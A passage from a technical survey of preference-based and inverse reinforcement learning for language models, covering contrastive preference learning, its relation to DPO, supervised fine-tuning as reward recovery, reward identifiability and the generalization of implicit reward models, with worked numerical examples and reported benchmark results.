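where Σ₊ runs over the preferred segment, Σ₋ runs over the rejected one, and t counts the steps within each. To compute it, one needs only the policy's probabilities for the recorded actions. The method has no reward model or value function, and the agent doesn't have to collect new data.

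Suppose β = 1, there is no discounting, and the corridor continues indefinitely away from the goal. The soft-optimal policy steps towards the goal with probability 0.839 and away with probability 0.161. The log-probabilities of the two segments are −0.352 and −3.648, so the model predicts a preference of σ(3.296), or about 96%. This differs slightly from the earlier 98% because soft values include the entropy bonus. Even the better action has a negative soft advantage, since the policy doesn't always choose it.

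The policy's probabilities must add up to one, as in DPO, so the constant that made the agent move back and forth in the corridor can't arise.

Hejna and colleagues call an advantage function "consistent" if it is the optimal advantage for some reward, and they prove that CPL always learns a consistent one. They use β·log π as the reward and show that π is optimal for it. Like the token-level match between Q-functions and rewards, this result holds even for an untrained policy, so consistency doesn't mean the implied reward resembles what people want.

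A separate theorem shows that minimizing CPL's loss does recover π*, the policy people want, if people follow the regret model with soft advantages, the policy class can represent π*, and there are unlimited preferences covering all possible segments.

### The link to DPO

If a KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus, the soft advantage is β·log(π*/π_ref), and the CPL loss compares sums of these log-ratios. When the segments are two complete responses to the same prompt and γ = 1, each sum is the log-ratio of the whole response, so the CPL loss equals the DPO loss. Hejna and colleagues prove this for segments that start from the same state and consist of a single action, such as an entire response.

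DPO's derivation assumes that people compare total rewards, whereas CPL's assumes that they judge by soft advantage. DPO's derivation works only if the soft values cancel. CPL replaces each advantage separately, so nothing has to cancel, and it can compare segments that begin in different places, stop halfway through a task or include random events.

Whether labelers judge decisions or outcomes matters for language model agents that use tools with random results. If two agents take the same risky action and only one succeeds, the loss treats a labeler as equally likely to prefer either agent. This is correct if the labeler judges the decision but wrong if they judge the result. A developer could reduce the mismatch by telling labelers whether to judge the decision or the result.

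*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) combines the KL version of CPL with labels that mark each segment as safe or unsafe. It trains simulated robots to satisfy people's preferences subject to a safety constraint. The paper reports better results than earlier methods, but the method's success depends on both kinds of feedback, so it is only indirect evidence for the regret model.

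### Too many solutions

A real dataset covers only a small part of what an agent could do. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where people have compared only the first two and chosen each equally often. The policies with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both minimize the loss, even though the second usually takes the action that nobody has judged. DPO has the same problem when comparisons leave out some responses.

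To favour actions that appear in the data, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. In the example, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.881 for the first policy and 1.426 for the second. Without λ, it is 0.693 for both. The change works because raising the probabilities of both segments by the same factor now lowers the loss instead of leaving it unchanged.

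The modified loss no longer comes from a proper model of choice. For the first policy, the formula gives each of the two possible preferences a probability of 0.414, so the probabilities add up to 0.828 instead of one. The theorem about recovering π* therefore doesn't cover the version of CPL that Hejna and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

### Robot tasks with simulated preferences

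Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, such as opening a drawer and picking an object from a bin. For each task, they recorded 2,500 attempts by a policy that succeeded about half the time, then cut 64-step segments from the recordings. They determined which segment was preferred using advantages from an "oracle", a separate agent trained until it always succeeded.

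The researchers mainly compared their method with preference-based implicit Q-learning (P-IQL), which fits a reward model under the partial return assumption, then trains a policy on the recorded data with reinforcement learning. They used two kinds of dataset. One had 2,500 segments with a label for every pair, and the other had 20,000 segments with only 10,000 comparisons.

CPL did better than the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policies received numerical descriptions of the scene and the comparisons were sparse. When the policies received camera images instead, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one with densely labelled data. With sparse comparisons, the two were about equal on most tasks. CPL generally did better with more comparisons per segment, while P-IQL sometimes got worse, perhaps because its reward model underfitted the larger set of labels.

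CPL was also smaller and faster to train than P-IQL. It used 2.1 million parameters rather than 9.6 million, and 200,000 training steps from images on a single GPU took 10.2 hours rather than 16.5. PPO didn't consistently beat CPL, even though it collected an extra 3.84 million steps of experience.

### Real human preferences

Hejna and colleagues also used existing human preferences about two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker. They had only 100 preferences for each "Medium-Expert" dataset and 500 for each "Medium-Replay" dataset. They trained a classifier to predict the preferences, then used its predictions to label many more pairs for CPL. The table compares CPL with P-IQL and with Preference Transformer, which uses the same reinforcement learning algorithm as P-IQL but a more elaborate reward model. Higher scores are better.

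| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Medium-Expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper-Medium-Replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Walker-Medium-Expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker-Medium-Replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |

CPL clearly led on Hopper-Medium-Expert but did much worse than both competitors on Walker-Medium-Replay. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker-Medium-Replay preferences may not follow the regret model, because a single person provided them using rules planned in advance. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. If it is right, CPL's performance depends heavily on how people were asked to judge.

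### Do the oracle's labels favour CPL?

The MetaWorld labels were based on an oracle's advantages, and CPL assumes that people judge by advantages too. The experiments therefore show that CPL can learn when its assumption holds, but they don't test whether it holds for people. Hejna and colleagues argue that these labels should also help P-IQL, because its reward model then learns an approximate advantage function, which makes a good policy easier to find. Knox and colleagues' 2023 results support this argument, though an approximate advantage function can mislead an agent about when to finish.

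Later results suggest that CPL is sensitive to how the labels are made. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), Cho, Ju and colleagues used the same six tasks and also took their labels from an oracle. Unlike Hejna and colleagues, they didn't retrain the oracle's value estimates on the recorded attempts, so their labels may have been noisier. They tested four datasets per task. In the 24 comparisons, CPL scored below P-IQL 23 times and below a policy that simply imitated the preferred segments 21 times. Cho and colleagues were testing their own rival method, but they gave every method the same labels.

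Their method, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), also accounts for which policy produced each segment. CPL scores an action as if optimal behaviour will follow it. Suppose the robot in the corridor steps towards the goal only 75% of the time. If it takes a correct step that leaves it four steps away, it will need eight more on average, so the expected total cost is 9, compared with the best possible cost of 5. The step has an optimal advantage of 0, but the robot's expected return is 4 below the optimum. Cho and colleagues call this shortfall "regret", and it includes the expected cost of later mistakes.

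In the maximum entropy setting, they prove that the negative of this quantity is

β·log π*(a|s) − β·D(s,a),

where D(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of later KL divergences between the policy that produced the segment and π*. PPL approximates D by looking a fixed number of steps ahead within the recorded segment. If it looks zero steps ahead, it reduces to CPL.

PPL scored above CPL in 22 of the 24 comparisons and above P-IQL in 14. The largest gains were on bin picking. With sparse comparisons and recordings from a mixture of better and worse policies, PPL succeeded 83.8% of the time, P-IQL 48.0% and CPL 18.0%. When the source of a segment is unknown, PPL can assume that it came from a policy that always takes the recorded actions. This worked nearly as well as knowing the source when all the recordings came from one policy, but noticeably worse when they came from a mixture.

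Information about the source clearly helped with these simulated labels. But people who watch a short clip usually don't know how the robot behaves the rest of the time, so they may be unable to judge the clip by the quantity PPL uses.

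## Does supervised fine-tuning already recover a reward?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and maximum entropy IRL both learn from demonstrations, but only IRL is designed to find a reward. If that reward can be any function, the two methods have the same best policy.

### Why the two problems share a solution

SFT and maximum entropy IRL both maximize the likelihood of the demonstrations, but SFT optimizes the policy directly, while maximum entropy IRL optimizes a reward and uses its soft-optimal policy. Zeng and colleagues point out that maximum entropy IRL has the same objective as SFT, with the added constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward.

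Requiring the policy to be soft-optimal for some reward excludes almost no policies, because any policy π that gives every response a positive probability is soft-optimal for the reward β·log(π/π_ref). With no limits on the reward, IRL therefore searches the same set of policies as SFT and finds the same maximum.

Suppose a demonstrator writes aa, ab, ba and bb with probabilities 0.5, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125. Given unlimited data, SFT reproduces these probabilities. With a uniform reference and β = 1, IRL gives rewards of 0.693, −0.693, 0 and −0.693, and the soft-optimal policy for these rewards has the same probabilities as the demonstrator. We could compute the same rewards from the SFT model without running IRL.

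Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove the token-level version using IQ-Learn, which searches for the Q-function whose implied rewards fit the demonstrations. With β = 1, no discounting and no regularizer on the reward, its objective for one demonstration is

Σ_t [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_0) = Σ_t [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t)] = Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t).

The first step only regroups the values, since V is zero at the end of the text. The result is the log-likelihood that SFT maximizes, with the model's logits as Q. SFT takes much less compute than IRL usually does because it searches over Q, which requires a sum over only the possible next tokens at each step, instead of searching over rewards, which requires a sum over all responses.

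The whole-response and token-level versions agree here because transitions are deterministic.

### What breaks the equality

Maximum entropy IRL and SFT can learn different policies when the reward class is restricted. When the reward could depend only on whether each token was `a`, maximum entropy IRL gave `aa` a probability of 0.469, while unrestricted SFT gave it 0.5.

A regularizer on the reward also separates them. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn as the minimization of

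E_expert[λ·(V(s) + log π(a|s) − γ·V(s′))² − log π(a|s)].

The last term is the ordinary SFT loss. The expression inside the square is the reward that the policy and values imply for the demonstrator's action, in units of λ. Wulfmeier and colleagues call the squared term temporal-difference regularization because it compares the values of successive states. Setting λ to zero gives SFT.

Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two answers in a single step and picks the first 80% of the time. SFT learns to pick it with probability 0.8. The best policy picks it 76.3% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 63.0% with λ = 1. Both figures are below 80% because the regularizer penalizes large rewards.

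Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and PaLM2 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters on summarization, translation and school mathematics. The IRL methods performed slightly better than SFT, most clearly in mathematics, and produced more varied responses. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT also flattens the policy, but strong bonuses greatly reduced performance, so the variety under IRL doesn't come only from flattening.

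Finite data creates a different problem. If a prompt has only one demonstration and the policy is unrestricted, SFT's optimal policy gives that response probability 1. IRL approaches the same policy by increasing the reward gap between that response and all others without bound. Neither solution is useful for new prompts, where the result depends on how the network generalizes, and a reward network may generalize differently from a policy network.

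### Reading a reward from the logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, use the equivalence to extract a reward from a pretrained or fine-tuned model without further training. They apply the token-level reward equation, with the logits as Q and no reference policy, and call the result the "endogenous reward". Its sum over a response is β·log π(y|x) plus a value that depends only on the prompt, so it ranks responses to the same prompt by how likely the model is to write them. Li, Xu and colleagues accept this consequence and note that responses frequent in the training data will have higher rewards.

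Whether that is a good ranking depends on who wrote the data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the assumptions behind the result. That assumption is plausible for carefully chosen example answers but much less so for web text. If 60% of the pages that answer a question repeat a misconception, the endogenous reward is higher for the misconception than for the correct answer.

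Li, Xu and colleagues prove that if the model is close to the expert, their reward predicts preferences close to the true ones. The predicted and true probabilities of preferring one response to another differ by at most β·H·ε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. At β = 1 and 100 tokens, the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if ε is below 0.02. The theorem also assumes that the expert's writing is soft-optimal for the same reward that determines people's comparisons. An expert who often writes an awkward phrase out of habit would violate this assumption.

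The paper also applies its theory to models that judge answers. In one existing method, a model is given a question and an answer and asked whether the answer is correct, and its probability of "Yes" is the score. The paper treats this as a special case in which "Yes" is the response. But the prompt includes the answer being judged, so two answers give two different prompts, and the prompt values don't cancel when we compare the scores. The theorem covers only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't justify this use. The method may still work well, because recognizing a correct answer is a different task from writing one.

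The reward is also less definite than some papers suggest. Li, Xu and colleagues say that even complete knowledge of the expert's policy isn't enough to identify the true reward. *LC-ERD* (2026), by contrast, claims that the logits give the unique minimal-norm reward that fits the data. Each set of logits implies a single reward, but many sets, each implying a different reward, give the same policy. And the smallest reward that fits a policy need not be the true one. In the four-response example with an entropy bonus, the reward with the smallest sum of squares assigns 0.751 to the second a in aa, while the true reward assigns it 1.386.

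### Training a model on its own reward

Suppose we take an SFT model, use log π_SFT as the reward, and train the model to maximize that reward plus an entropy bonus with β = 1. The soft-optimal policy is exp(log π_SFT) = π_SFT, so a reward derived only from the policy can't improve it under the regularization used to define that reward. Any gain has to come from a change in the objective, additional information, or errors in the original training.

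Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty from the SFT model can help. With β = 1 again, the best policy squares each response's SFT probability and renormalizes. The probability of aa rises from 0.5 to 0.727, and the expected true reward rises from 0.866 to 1.134. The reward rises because the demonstrator chose better responses more often, so reducing the randomness makes mistakes less frequent. For the misconception that appears 60% of the time, the same procedure raises the probability to 69%.

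Li, Xu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can also correct SFT's compounding errors. A model that picks one unusual token may then be continuing a text unlike any demonstration, which makes another mistake more likely. In the standard worst-case analysis, the loss of reward grows with the square of the response length. They claim that training on the endogenous reward makes the loss grow only linearly.

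That would be a substantial improvement for long responses, but the comparison is between upper bounds, and a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a better policy. Whether the quadratic bound describes SFT is also disputed. Zeng and colleagues cite it in favour of IRL, but they also cite a recent analysis in which performance doesn't deteriorate on long tasks when the SFT loss is minimized exactly. They know of no study of how imperfect optimization affects that result. If compounding errors come from imperfect training, a reward extracted from the same model may contain the same errors.

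*Beyond Imitation* offers the clearest experimental test. Its authors fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 prompts and demonstrations from the Open-Orca dataset, then trained them further on the same prompts with reinforcement learning. Each token's reward was

log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s),

where π_half is a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT. GPT-4o compared the final models' answers with those of the SFT models. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, where 50% would mean no improvement.

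| Model | Full method | Same reward, given only at the end | log π_SFT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 49.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 48.1% |

The reward that the theory extracts from SFT, log π_SFT, made all four models worse, with win rates below 50% in 11 of 12 cases across three benchmarks. *Beyond Imitation* attributes this to length. Log-probabilities are never positive, so shorter responses usually get a higher reward. Subtracting the earlier model's log-probability largely removes the incentive to write short responses.

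The subtraction also adds information, since the final model alone isn't enough to tell what the second half of SFT changed. Suppose an answer's probability rose from 0.4 at the halfway point to 0.5 at the end. With a KL penalty toward the final SFT model, the soft-optimal policy for this reward gives the answer a probability of 0.6 at β = 1 and 0.983 at β = 0.1. Training on this reward therefore continues in the direction SFT was already moving. That direction appears to have been good in these experiments, but another dataset could just as easily teach a bad habit late in training.

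Giving every token its own reward mattered less than this subtraction. On Arena-Hard, it added at most 2.2 points for three of the models, but 10.9 for Mistral. *Beyond Imitation* gives one example in which the token rewards locate a mistake. When the researchers changed the correct overtime multiplier in a worked solution from 1.2 to 2.2, the wrong digit received a low reward, but a single example can't establish how reliably this happens.

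The paper also proves that errors in the reward are at most proportional to errors in the policy. But this theorem requires a strongly convex regularizer on the reward, and the equivalence with SFT holds only without one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the reward extracted from ordinary SFT is accurate.

### Learning a reward and a policy together

A separate reward network can learn how the model's own responses differ from the demonstrations, which SFT's loss leaves out. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) alternate between adjusting the reward to score demonstrations above responses sampled from the current model and training the model on that reward with a KL penalty. No one has to compare responses, because the method assumes that the demonstration is always better.

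With an unrestricted reward and perfect optimization, this procedure would also end at the demonstrator's policy. Once the model's responses have the same distribution as the demonstrations, no reward function can score one higher than the other on average. In practice, sampling from the model reveals mistakes it makes in its own text, and SFT doesn't involve this sampling.

The 2025 paper proves that the difference between the sample-based objective and the true one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The bound has no term for the size of the reward class, so it applies to a reward chosen in advance and doesn't cover one fitted to the same demonstrations, which is the case that matters in training.

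Zeng and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of AI-written conversations. They trained it further on the same dataset and scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions with answers graded from 1 to 10. They compared IRL with self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which also treats demonstrations as preferred and the model's samples as rejected, but trains the policy directly with a DPO-style loss.

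| Method | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 6.16 | 3.29 |
| IRL with a separate reward network | 6.33 | 6.60 |

The SFT model scored 5.37, so both methods extracted something from UltraChat that SFT had not. The first-round difference between the two methods is small. SPIN's collapse in the second round is evidence that a separate reward network can make repeated training more stable, but this comparison used only one model and one dataset, so it's unclear how general the result is.

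The improvement most likely comes from the rejected responses. They contain no new human judgments, but the reward network can learn from them which features separate the model's writing from the demonstrations. Some of those features may concern quality and others only style. A longer answer with more headings could get a high reward simply because it looks like the demonstrations.

Adding the usual loss on human comparisons to this objective trains a single reward on both kinds of data. Zeng and colleagues call this alignment with integrated human feedback (AIHF). On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model scores the preferred response higher, AIHF averaged 72.6%, compared with 71.2% for a reward model trained only on comparisons. The demonstrations seem to have added a little information that the comparisons lacked.

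### RLHF as imitation of preferred responses

If SFT is a form of IRL, one can also ask whether RLHF is a form of imitation. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue that it is. They treat the responses people preferred as demonstrations and fit the policy π_ref·exp(r)/Z to them by maximum likelihood. For a preferred response y_w, the loss is

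−r(x, y_w) + log Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)).

The sum is too large to compute, so they replace the reference with a distribution that gives y_w and the rejected response y_l probability 1/2 each. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The reinforcement learning step then minimizes the KL divergence of the trained model from π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z. At β = 1, this target is the policy that the first step fitted to the preferred responses.

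Replacing the reference changes the answer. In the four-response example, suppose each pair is two independent draws from the uniform reference, and people choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model. The preferred response is then aa 34.6% of the time, ba 27.1%, and ab and bb 19.2% each. A model that imitated the preferred responses exactly would write each response at these rates. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF recovers the true reward differences, and at β = 1 the trained model writes aa 50% of the time.

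RLHF comes closer to imitation at β = 2, where the RLHF policy produces aa 36.9% of the time. When reward differences are small, imitating the preferred response in each pair is approximately the same as RLHF with β = 2. Developers often use a much smaller β. At β = 0.1, the RLHF policy produces aa 99.9% of the time, far more often than aa appears among the preferred responses.

This also bears on why SFT on preferred responses usually does worse than RLHF. Xiao and colleagues say the two would reach the same policy with full data coverage and unlimited computation, and attribute the practical gap to the direction of the KL divergence. SFT's direction penalizes a model for missing any response in the data, so a limited model spreads its probability widely. RLHF's direction lets it concentrate on a few good responses. This effect may well contribute, but the four-response example has a gap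 even with unlimited data and a model that can represent any policy. SFT on the preferred responses ignores the rejected ones, while RLHF uses them to estimate the reward and can then favour high-reward responses more strongly than the people who made the choices did.

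## What does an implicit reward identify?

If training has reached the soft-optimal policy, the implicit reward of a complete response, β·log(π/π_ref), is its true reward minus a constant for the prompt. The implicit reward of a single token is its soft advantage, and many sets of token rewards produce the same soft advantages.

### Complete responses

If people follow the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses to a prompt determine the rewards up to that constant.

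To infer the same differences from a trained model, we also need to know β and the reference policy. If we assume β = 1 for a model trained at β = 0.1, we will infer differences ten times too large. Using the wrong reference policy also changes the inferred reward, because an inferred reward is always relative to a prior.

The missing constant matters when we compare responses to different prompts. In the four-response example, aa has a reward of 1.386 and an implicit reward of 0.693. If every response to some other prompt has a reward of 5, they all have an implicit reward of zero. Ranking by implicit reward would then put aa above all of them. Comparisons within each prompt can't correct this, because they contain no information about how rewards for one prompt compare with rewards for the other.

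### Tokens

In the four-response example, the model chooses a token in three states: the start, the text a and the text b. Each state offers two tokens, so there are six token rewards. The policy gives only three independent probabilities, one per state, so three numbers remain free. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that one number per state remains free for any number of states and actions.

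They also prove that the free numbers are the soft values. For a discounted problem, one can choose any function V of the state, and exactly one reward then has both V as its soft value and the observed policy as its optimum. With a reference policy included, that reward is

r(s,a) = β·log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)].

This is the reward equation from the token-level derivation of DPO, where a known reward determined V. An observer who has only the policy can choose V freely. Setting V to zero everywhere gives the log-ratio.

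Text generation usually has a last step and no discounting. For this case, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping whose potential is zero after the last step. The potentials then cancel along a response, except for a term that depends only on the prompt, so the token-level result agrees with the one for complete responses.

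Without the condition on the last step, shaping could change which response is best. For example, if the finished text ab had a potential of 5 and all other texts had a potential of zero, shaping would raise the total reward of ab from 0 to 5 and make it the best response. Rafailov and colleagues omit this condition from their definition of equivalent rewards, although the theorem that follows sets the value of finished text to zero.

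Collecting more demonstrations doesn't remove the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But their measure of error doesn't count changes in the reward that leave behaviour the same.

### Choosing one reward

All four sets of token rewards below have the same soft-optimal policy in the four-response example, with β = 1 and a uniform reference.

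| Text so far | Next token | True reward | Soft advantage | a always worth 0 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | a | 0 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.121 |
| (start) | b | 0 | −0.288 | −0.693 | −0.202 |
| a | a | 1.386 | 0.470 | 0 | 0.399 |
| a | b | 0 | −0.916 | −1.386 | −0.988 |
| b | a | 0.693 | 0.288 | 0 | 0.029 |
| b | b | 0 | −0.405 | −0.693 | −0.664 |

Economists usually choose between such rewards by using an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward they already know. Kang traces the method to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and gives the example of a model of when to replace bus engines, where the anchor is replacing the engine because the modeller knows what a new one costs.

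Suppose we know that b always has zero reward. After a first a, the log-ratio of b is −0.916. Since b has no reward and nothing follows it, V there must be 0.916. The same argument gives V = 0.405 after a first b. At the start, b has a log-ratio of −0.288 and leads to a state where V = 0.405, so V is 0.693. Putting these values into the reward equation recovers the true reward of every token, including the constant for the prompt.

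If we wrongly assume that a is the token with zero reward, we get the fifth column of the table, where starting with b has a reward of −0.693 instead of its true reward of 0. Kang calls the anchor a normalization because every policy is compatible with it, which also means that no amount of behaviour could show that the anchor was wrong.

To use the end token as an anchor for text, we would need to know the reward for stopping at every point. We could then calculate V at each point from the end token's log-ratio. In ordinary RLHF, that reward is the reward model's score, which is what we are trying to recover. We could instead use the fact that all the other tokens have zero reward, which determines everything except the constant for the prompt. That works for recovering the score a developer assigned, but people who compare responses may care about individual words, and so may give those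 tokens nonzero reward.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the compatible reward with the smallest average square, weighted by how often the expert visits each state and action. The last column applies the same idea to the example, without discounting and with a KL penalty. It spreads credit over both tokens of aa, although only the second earns a reward. The authors acknowledge that their method selects one of the compatible rewards and doesn't remove the ambiguity. But the selected reward is unique and stable, so they can prove how quickly an estimate approaches it as data accumulate.

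*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors that favour sparse or low-rank rewards, and reports better interpretability and transfer than existing methods in several gridworlds. A sparsity prior would identify the true reward in the four-response example, because the true reward has two nonzero entries and every other compatible reward has more. But it would work there because the true reward happens to be sparse. If people cared a little about every token, the same prior would select the wrong reward.

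### Evidence from a second setting

The methods above all add an assumption about the reward. Cao and colleagues show that observing new behaviour can sometimes replace such an assumption. If a demonstrator pursues the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

In the example, suppose a demonstrator with the true reward discounts the second token's reward by γ = 0.5. A good second token then counts for less, and the demonstrator starts with *a* 56.4% of the time, down from 62.5%. If the soft advantages were the reward, the figure would still be 62.5%, because their soft value is zero everywhere, which leaves no future value to discount. Knox and colleagues make the same point about ordinary advantages, where the discount factor also stops affecting the optimal policy. An observer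 can therefore distinguish two rewards that were indistinguishable at γ = 1. The observer still couldn't tell whether some amount of reward had moved from every first token to every second token, so the constant takes a slightly different form in this two-step task.

Changing the environment can distinguish a reward from its shaped versions when the reward is assigned to the chosen action, regardless of the next state. The shaping term then includes the expected potential of the next state in the original environment. If actions start leading to different states while their rewards stay the same, the potentials no longer cancel.

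Language models offer few natural experiments of this kind. Developers rarely discount rewards, and appending a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. Training on the same reward from a different reference model doesn't help identify the reward either, because shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged for every reference model.

Adversarial IRL, which trains a reward to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a learner's, tries to identify the reward by assuming that it depends only on the state. Kang shows that, even with deterministic transitions, identification also requires a condition on how states connect. If two states are linked whenever a single earlier state can lead directly to both, the links must join all the states into one network. Text fails this condition because two texts have a common predecessor only if they are identical up to their last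 token, so the links never join texts of different lengths.

### "Optimal for some reward"

Every language model is soft-optimal for some reward because Q-functions and rewards map one-to-one (Lemma 1), so soft-optimality alone isn't evidence that a model has a goal. Rafailov and colleagues add that the reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. The simplest choice of reward, β·log π, makes the policy optimal only because we defined that reward from the policy.

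Even a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time is soft-optimal in this sense, although it is not trying to land heads. With a fair coin as the reference and β = 1, its implicit reward is 0.847 higher for heads than for tails.

The claim becomes informative if we restrict the reward before looking at the behaviour. A reward with far fewer free parameters than the policy can fail to fit, so a successful fit is evidence about the behaviour. In the earlier feature-matching example, the demonstrator was not soft-optimal for any reward that only counted how many tokens were a. The reward β·log π always fits because it has as many free parameters as the policy.

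A stronger test is whether the reward predicts behaviour when circumstances change. Cao and colleagues motivate their work with the Lucas critique, an argument from economics that people change their decision rules when economic policy changes, so a model fitted to their old decisions may fail under new conditions. Inferring a reward is useful because the reward might stay the same when the decision rule changes.

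Suppose we add a filter to the four-response model that changes aa to ab, and tell the model about it. Starting with a now always leads to a reward of zero. A model that chose its first token by planning for the reward would start with a only 40% of the time. One that had only learned which tokens to write would still start with a 62.5% of the time. Both policies are soft-optimal for some reward, so Lemma 1 doesn't determine which to expect. The shaping ambiguity doesn't affect this test, because every reward in the class implies 40% as long as the reward depends on the filtered text.

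Passing one such test would be weak evidence, especially if training had included similar filters, because the model could have learned the adjustment as another habit. A convincing case would need one reward, fixed in advance, to predict behaviour across many unfamiliar changes better than an account based on imitation or habit does. It could also help if researchers found that the network represented how good different outcomes were, and that altering those representations changed its choices as predicted. Knowing what reward the developer used isn't enough, because a model can earn that reward in training for several different reasons.

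### Moving the log-ratio to another model

If the log-ratio captures what training changed, one could try adding it to a different model. A developer might tune a small model and apply its log-ratio to a large one, which avoids the cost of tuning the large model. Proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning both work this way. Rafailov and colleagues describe the general method, which multiplies the new base model's probability for each token by the tuned model's probability divided by its reference's, then renormalizes. (They also allow an exponent on this ratio, to strengthen or weaken the change.)

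For complete responses, the idea is exact if the tuned model is soft-optimal. Its log-ratio is r/β minus a constant, so multiplying the base model's probability of each response by the ratio and renormalizing once gives

π_base(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z_base,

the soft-optimal policy for the new base. But renormalizing over complete responses requires a sum over all of them, so in practice the method works token by token. That introduces an error, because each token's log-ratio includes soft values that were computed under the old reference.

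In the four-response example, suppose the new base model is uniform except that the probability of a second *a* after a first *a* is 0.2. As before, β = 1.

| | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Soft-optimal for the new base | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.323 | 0.161 |
| Log-ratios added token by token | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The first token is *a* with probability 0.516 under the true optimum and 0.625 under the token-by-token method. The old reference followed a first *a* with a second *a* half the time, which made the first *a* worth 0.223. The new base model is less likely to complete the high-reward response, so the first *a* should score only 0.032. The second token's probabilities are correct in both cases because no future value remains after it.

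The error is modest here. The token-by-token policy has a penalized reward of 0.414, compared with 0.312 for the base model and 0.438 for the optimum, so it achieves about 81% of the possible improvement.

It can be much worse when β is small and the models differ more. Let β = 0.1, and suppose the new base model follows a first a with a second only once in a million times. The optimal policy then rarely writes aa and writes ba 99.5% of the time. The token-by-token method still chooses a as its first token 99.9% of the time, and it writes ab, one of the two worst responses, about 49% of the time. Its penalized reward is 0.004, compared with 0.173 for the unmodified base model.

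The method is exact whenever moving from the old reference to the new base changes the soft value of every possible next text by the same amount. Two models from the same family might come close to this, but we can't tell from a log-ratio whether they do. One could learn soft values for the new base, which requires estimating how its own continuations would turn out. Soft best-of-n needs no token values if it samples complete responses from the new base and weights each one by π/π_ref for the whole response, but it may need a very large sample when the base rarely produces the best responses.

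## How well do implicit rewards work as reward models?

If training reached the soft-optimal policy, the implicit reward would rank every pair of responses to a prompt as the true reward does. A real model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it may rank new responses incorrectly. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO generalizes to unfamiliar data compared with learning an explicit reward.

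An explicit reward model usually starts from the same pretrained network as an implicit one, but replaces the layer that produces next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number for the whole response. Both can train on the same comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss. Researchers mostly compare them by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score (50% for random guessing).

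### Ranking responses from other datasets

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), Lin, Seto and colleagues trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets, which covered chat, summarization and question answering.

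On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate, at 76.7% and 76.6% averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. On the other datasets, the implicit rewards averaged 63.5% and the explicit ones 66.3%. The explicit rewards were more accurate there in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 4.9 percentage points.

Datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied each separately, using Gemma-2B. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For new responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 8B write the responses and GPT-4 judge them. The explicit model was more accurate in both tests.

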